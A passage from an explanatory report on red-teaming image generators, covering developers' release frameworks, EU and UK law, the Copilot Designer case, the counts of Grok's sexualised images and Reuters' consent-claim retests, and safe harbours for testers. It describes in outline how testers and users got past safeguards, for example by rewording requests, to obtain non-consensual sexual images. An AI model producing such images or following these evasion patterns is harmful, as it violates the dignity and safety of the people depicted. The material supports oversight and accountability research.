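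Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could publish selected examples of findings that influenced their decisions. A useful entry would include the model snapshot tested, what the tester achieved, what the developer decided and whether the same tester could still do it afterwards, but it could leave out the method of attack. It would also help to include findings that the developer chose not to act on, since a list of only successful fixes would make testing look more influential than it was.

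### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve AI. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each category, and a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

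OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Impersonation, sexual content and copyright infringement do not trigger these thresholds, even though a sexual deepfake can ruin someone's life. OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People must also have been unable to cause the harm with the tools of 2021.

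When OpenAI applied the framework to Images 2.5, an image model, it adapted its biology and cybersecurity tests by asking the model to draw its reasoning and answers as text in a picture. The model did not reach the High threshold in either category, but OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk anyway. No comparable threshold exists for how well the model can fake a nude photograph of a real person, a risk that OpenAI raises in the model's system card.

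OpenAI's filters and usage rules cover harms below the framework's threshold, and the company publishes failure rates for some of them. However, the framework does not explain who weighs those rates or how high they would have to be to stop a release. OpenAI's commitments to publish its reasoning and, where feasible, to bring in outside evaluators also concern the tracked categories.

### What happened to persuasion

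OpenAI's framework used to cover impersonation as a persuasion risk. Its first version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In December 2024, Sora's system card listed impersonation, misinformation and social engineering as possible persuasion risks. OpenAI responded by blocking likenesses of well-known public figures and adding marks of origin to videos.

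Four months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because the risks of persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm. It said it would handle those risks through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

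There is a reasonable case for the change, because a framework for preventing mass deaths could lose focus if it also had to cover fake celebrity advertisements. But OpenAI did not replace the old category with a separate release threshold for less catastrophic harms, so findings about impersonation lost a formal route to the people who approve launches.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It brings back part of the subject by including "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. This category might cover a campaign of fake speeches attributed to a candidate, but it would not cover a phone call to one pensioner that imitates a grandson's voice.

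OpenAI has set no risk levels for this category and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, since a single fake speech may look harmless until thousands of accounts post it on the same day. The argument is weaker for imitating a particular person, which testers can attempt before release. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

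### Who decides at Google

Content risks have a more direct role in Google's published procedure. According to Google's model card for Imagen 4, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed test results before making release decisions. Those tests covered explicit sexual content and "over-sexualization", and a team independent of the developers ran separate checks that included child safety. Google says the same council also reviewed Veo 3. Google reviews the products built on a model separately, which matters because the same image model can have different filters in different apps.

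By February 2026, Google was describing a "Launch Review forum" at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. The forum may have replaced the council or taken over part of its work.

Google also uses release thresholds for at least one risk outside the catastrophic categories. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed. A developer can therefore set a pass mark for content safety before it sees the results. It might also want people to check a failed test before acting on it. According to the same card, staff reviewed the content behind the model's losses in automated safety tests and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

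Unlike OpenAI, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks, as a research category. The category concerns a model's ability to manipulate people in direct conversation, so a convincing fake video of a politician would not necessarily count. Google had outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research assess its Gemini 3 model, but it describes their work in connection with severe risks, not impersonation or copyright.

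### Choosing a threshold

Whoever makes the decision has to weigh two kinds of error: allowing violating requests and blocking legitimate ones. Suppose an image filter blocks 96% of violating requests and 2% of legitimate ones, while a stricter setting would block 98% and 4%. These figures are invented but similar to OpenAI's results for Sora 2. The table shows what the stricter setting would change for every million requests.

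| Share of requests that violate the rules | Extra violations stopped | Extra legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per violation stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 19,980 | 999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | About 20,000 | About 100,000 |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. When violations are rare, a stricter setting has few of them left to catch but still affects nearly every legitimate user. It is worth using if:

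harm of a missed violation / harm of a wrongful refusal > (b × (1 − v)) / (c × v)

Here v is the share of requests that violate the rules, b is the increase in the share of legitimate requests blocked, and c is the increase in the share of violations caught. In this example, b and c are both 0.02, so they cancel and leave (1 − v) / v.

Suppose the developer considers a mildly suggestive picture as bad as 50 wrongful refusals. It should choose the stricter setting if one request in ten violates the rules, but not if one in 1,000 does. If it considers a sexual deepfake of a real person as bad as 5,000 wrongful refusals, it should choose the stricter setting even if only one request in 1,000 violates the rules, but the looser setting if one in 100,000 does.

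One product can therefore sensibly use several thresholds. A request to edit an uploaded photograph of a person may be more likely to be abusive than a typed request for a landscape, and a failure would do more harm. Both are reasons for stricter checks on uploads, which OpenAI chose for Sora.

Red-teaming can't supply v, because testers break the rules on purpose, and no test can determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one deepfake. Wrongful refusals and missed deepfakes also harm different people. A customer who can't edit a holiday photograph may cancel a subscription, while the woman in a deepfake may never have used the product. A company that considers only its customers' complaints will give too little weight to the harm done to her.

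### Limits set by outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues call for "externally specified thresholds" but do not propose a figure or say who should set it. They also want more public input into how models should behave.

A percentage alone would not be enough for such a threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed unsafe images to get through on no more than 1% of adversarial sexual prompts. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, Sunburst would pass with 0.52% and Flare would fail with 1.04%. Those rates probably represent one failure for Sunburst and two for Flare, so a single image could decide whether a product was legal. A developer could also pass by choosing easier prompts or a more lenient grader. The regulator would need to specify the prompts, the sample size and the grading method, and keep some of the prompts secret.

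Legislators have so far set limits mainly on intimate images. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires certain platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The Act also makes publishing such images a crime, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summary *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The FTC began enforcing the removal rules in May 2026. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) explains that platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove an image, real or fake, and any known identical copies.

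The removal duty applies to platforms, not to AI developers as such, and does not require anyone to test a model before release. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a platform, which includes public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content. An app like Sora, with a public feed of users' videos, might qualify, but an image generator that only returns pictures privately to the user who requested them probably would not.

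The European Union has gone further by banning some AI systems themselves. Regulation 2026/1744, summarised in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, added two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. The first concerns child sexual abuse material, and the second concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities, made without that person's consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) notes that the second ban covers using such a system as well as putting it on the market.

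Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces these bans to the member states' governments and the European Parliament, which were concerned about "nudifier" apps. The European Commission had not proposed them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the final law covers both apps designed to undress people and systems for which such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

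That wording could make red-teaming legally important even though it does not expressly require testing. A developer would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate if it had never tried to get past them. If a tester repeatedly produced sexual images of a volunteer, the developer could hardly argue later that the problem was unforeseeable. A record of such a finding could therefore help a developer that fixed the problem and count against one that released the product unchanged. It remains unclear how often a failure must recur to count as reproducible.

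The ban does not cover much of this subject. Cuatrecasas points out that an edit is not "manipulation" under the law if it neither makes any intimate part more visible nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. A cloned voice used to ask for money is also outside the ban, as is an unlicensed picture of Batman. For CSAM, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions a defence that depends on each member state's law, so what testers may lawfully do could vary between countries.

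The AI Act also requires deepfakes to be labelled. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that this requirement applies to systems launched from 2 August 2026. Orrick adds that developers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with the Act's transparency rules for synthetic content. Labels can help viewers recognise a fake but do not prevent people from making one.

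EU rules on the most advanced general-purpose models come closer to requiring tests before release, because they require developers to assess "systemic" risks. OpenAI's framework for complying with the rules lists these risks as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It does not list ordinary impersonation, sexual content or copyright infringement.

In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise tests for illegal images but does not require developers to run them.

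## Testing by uninvited outsiders after release

Once a product is public, its developer no longer chooses who tests it. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups and security companies can sign up like any other customer, as they did to test voice-cloning products and Sora 2's consent check. They decide what to look for and can publish what they find without the developer's approval.

Some outside testers send the product their own requests, often only a few dozen. Others collect outputs that users have made public, which can show how common a failure is in ordinary use. This second method works only for products whose outputs are publicly visible. Pictures made in ChatGPT normally stay in private conversations, but xAI's Grok can post its pictures publicly on the social network X.

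Outsiders see only the request and the result. If a product returns an error message, they can't tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the picture or a server failed. They also don't know how many other users' requests the product refused, and the developer may change a filter between two tests without announcing it. They would need the developer's logs to answer these questions.

### Copilot Designer

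In December 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones found that he could get around some of the safeguards on Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3, according to Capital Brief. Jones was only partly an outsider. The Boston television station WHDH reports that he told Microsoft's board he worked on red-teaming and had spent months testing both the tool and DALL·E 3. But he did not work for OpenAI, and he made his findings public against his employer's wishes.

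Jones was most worried about harmful content that nobody had requested. When he asked for a picture of a car accident, for example, some results included a sexually objectified woman. Quartz reports that he also got images of teenagers with assault rifles and images that might infringe copyright.

Microsoft referred Jones to OpenAI. After getting no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL·E 3, and he says Microsoft's lawyers made him delete it. In January 2024 he wrote to American politicians. OpenAI said that it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft took the same position. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because neither the technique nor the companies' logs are public.

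Sexual AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in the same month. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used a Microsoft image generator, among other tools. Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the explicit pictures but had strengthened its safeguards.

On 6 March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes his complaint that Microsoft had refused to suspend public use of the tool until it had better safeguards. According to Fortune (2024), he had also met Senate staff. The FTC confirmed only that it had received his letter. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns through its internal channels. Within days it blocked some of the terms Jones had highlighted, but the broadcaster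 CNBC found that other problems remained.

Earlier testing had already found the unrequested sexual pictures. OpenAI reported in October 2023 that they still appeared in response to 0.7% of innocent prompts of the kind likely to cause them. At that rate, someone who made 500 such requests would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Jones's finding is therefore compatible with OpenAI's figure, and may reflect only what a persistent user would see at a failure rate OpenAI had accepted.

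It is also possible that Copilot Designer did worse than OpenAI's own system. OpenAI's published tests covered that system, while Microsoft used the same model in its own product with its own filters. Neither company has published results showing whether OpenAI's remedy, which steered a racy picture towards an acceptable one, worked in Microsoft's tool. Nor can this be determined from Jones's letters, because he reported examples without saying how many attempts he made.

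The people who made the celebrity pictures also exploited weaknesses that OpenAI's testers had already found. DALL·E 3 could draw public figures from hints and produce sexual pictures from innocent words. The public record contains no test of whether Microsoft's filters stopped a request that combined the two.

### Counting Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs by asking Grok to undress the people pictured or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days after Musk's post, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

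Four sets of outsiders estimated how many of the pictures were sexual.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European research group | 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering by content | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | Pictures that Grok's account posted during 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
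| The New York Times | 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised pictures of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 pictures from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised pictures of women, men or children |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports Oh's count. The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. It estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million pictures were sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at just over three million.

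Sampling error explains little of the gap between 41% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error below one percentage point. Definitions explain more of it, since the New York Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If that share also held in the Center's sample, counting only women would close about half of the gap.

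The number of sexualised pictures of children is much less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the Center extrapolated from its sample of 20,000 to an estimated 4.6 million pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised pictures of children in the sample and so estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support that wording, since 23,000 is a central estimate and the Center's definition included swimwear, which may not meet the legal test.

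None of the counts measured consent directly. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its total may include people who asked for pictures of themselves. The AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. Among 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The figure covers all requests, including plain questions, but it suggests that most people were not calling on Grok about their own posts. Bouchaud also found that only 6% of the pictures showed recognisable public figures, so a safeguard built around a list of famous names would have protected few of the people affected.

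These counts have an advantage over red-teaming because they describe what real users got, but they leave out the requests Grok refused and everything people made privately in its app or on its website.

### Retests after xAI's changes

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. The number of pictures dropped sharply, but Futurism notes that paying users could still undress people in images. The following week, X said that nobody could use Grok's public account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such pictures in places where they were illegal, according to PBS, so a tester's location could affect the result. Conger and colleagues found that the public account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the app and website still made sexual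 content.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in the second half of January, using fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They could therefore falsely tell Grok that a colleague had not consented, without harming anyone who really had not. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade them.

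On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%, down from 82%. A difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters said it couldn't tell whether the model, the rules or chance was responsible, and X and xAI did not answer its questions about changes. Only seven of the failed attempts produced a message calling the request inappropriate. Others produced no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else.

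The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. This comparison is more informative than Grok's failure rate alone because it shows that other companies could already block these requests, though it doesn't show how their products would handle an attacker who adapted to them. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so its figures don't cover the most serious content.

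Later checks also found gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that the new safeguards stopped some obvious requests but that users could get round them by rewording. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos on Grok's site, including some of celebrities and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, but this did not show that Grok would refuse to make the same pictures again.

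### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January and later restored access. The UK communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service.

Ofcom can demand internal information that a journalist can't get, and it has also tested the product as a user would. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, for which researchers at Ofcom used accounts and devices that it controlled. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so the investigation covers Grok as people use it on X but not the separate app, which continued to make sexual pictures after X restricted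 the public account.

The case was still open in October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom has not yet made a finding on that, and its October update did not include the results of the audit. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

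The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, which was still pending in early December. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered it to stop generating non-consensual explicit pictures. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now xAI's owner, in November. The two states accuse SpaceX of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). New Mexico sued both Musk and his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

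### Had anyone tested Grok before?

There was at least one public warning before xAI launched photo editing on X. In August 2025, four months before the launch, a journalist at The Verge tried the "spicy" mode of Grok's new video generator and got topless videos of Taylor Swift on first use, without asking for nudity. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN quotes the test in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. The video generator was a different feature, but the test showed that Grok would sexualise a real person.

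Formal risk assessment seems not to have covered Grok. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

This still doesn't show whether xAI red-teamed the editing feature before launch. Internal testers might have missed the problem, or reported it and been overruled, as New Mexico's allegation would suggest. They might never have tried Grok on X, where anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and publish the result to that person's followers. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and better testers would have helped only if nobody at xAI already knew about the problem.

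### When the tester sells the cure

Outside testers may benefit from reporting a larger number, which can attract supporters to a campaign group or customers to a security company. Enkrypt AI, an American company, sells tools for finding and blocking unsafe AI output. In May 2025 it reported that Mistral's multimodal models Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text that could help someone sexually exploit children. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with Thorn on red-teaming and would study the results.

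A ratio like this can be alarming even when it depends on very few failures. If one model fails on 60 of 100 prompts and another fails on 1, the first is 60 times as likely to fail. One more failure by the second would halve that ratio to 30. Readers need the number of prompts and failures for each model, and some idea of how often the grader was wrong.

Van Doren and Ford, a separate team, found results that support the direction of Enkrypt's claim. In their comparison, which covered other harms, Pixtral 12B gave harmful replies about three times as often as GPT-4o and nearly six times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Because the harms differed, these results don't refute Enkrypt's factor of 60 for child exploitation, but that factor doesn't measure how much less safe Mistral's models were in general.

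A tester's commercial interest justifies checking its results but not dismissing them, and the same applies to a developer's own reassuring figures. Mistral could have answered Enkrypt more fully by running the prompts itself and publishing its count.

### Barriers to independent testing

An uninvited tester often has to break the product's rules to find out whether its safeguards work. The developer can then threaten legal action or close the account, which may end the study. Collecting public posts is also risky. In 2023, Musk's company sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over data the center had gathered from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the German research group AlgorithmWatch says X also blocked its work on sexualised images.

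*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI developers. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and in the public interest and who follow established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would be a promise not to close their accounts for such work. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) reports that more than 100 academics, executives and other experts called for better support for independent research in an open letter published about a day before Jones wrote to the FTC.

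The main difficulty, as with a legal defence for testers, is that an abuser can claim to be a tester. Developers therefore want to decide who is acting in good faith, and in 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues object that this leaves researchers dependent on a company that their findings may embarrass. Having a university or another independent body approve researchers beforehand would address both concerns, but it would be slow for a journalist responding to breaking news.

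A developer's promise also can't stop a prosecutor from charging a tester who generates child sexual abuse material, or stop a person in a photograph from suing. For the Grok failures, a safe harbour would have protected Reuters' reporters from losing their accounts, but it would not have made it legal to test the most serious cases.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a central body to pass each report to every company affected. Such a body could be useful in cases like Jones's. His finding concerned OpenAI's model inside Microsoft's product, and each company could treat it as at least partly the other's problem. A central body would have sent his report to both, and to any other business using DALL·E 3. Sharing reports this way would also spread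 working attacks to more people, so the body would need to withhold some details until the companies had fixed the flaw.

Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid outsiders who found ways round their safeguards, but the rewards they announced in 2024 and 2025 were mainly for attacks that could help people make weapons, and would not have covered a reliable way to make a stranger in a photograph appear nude.
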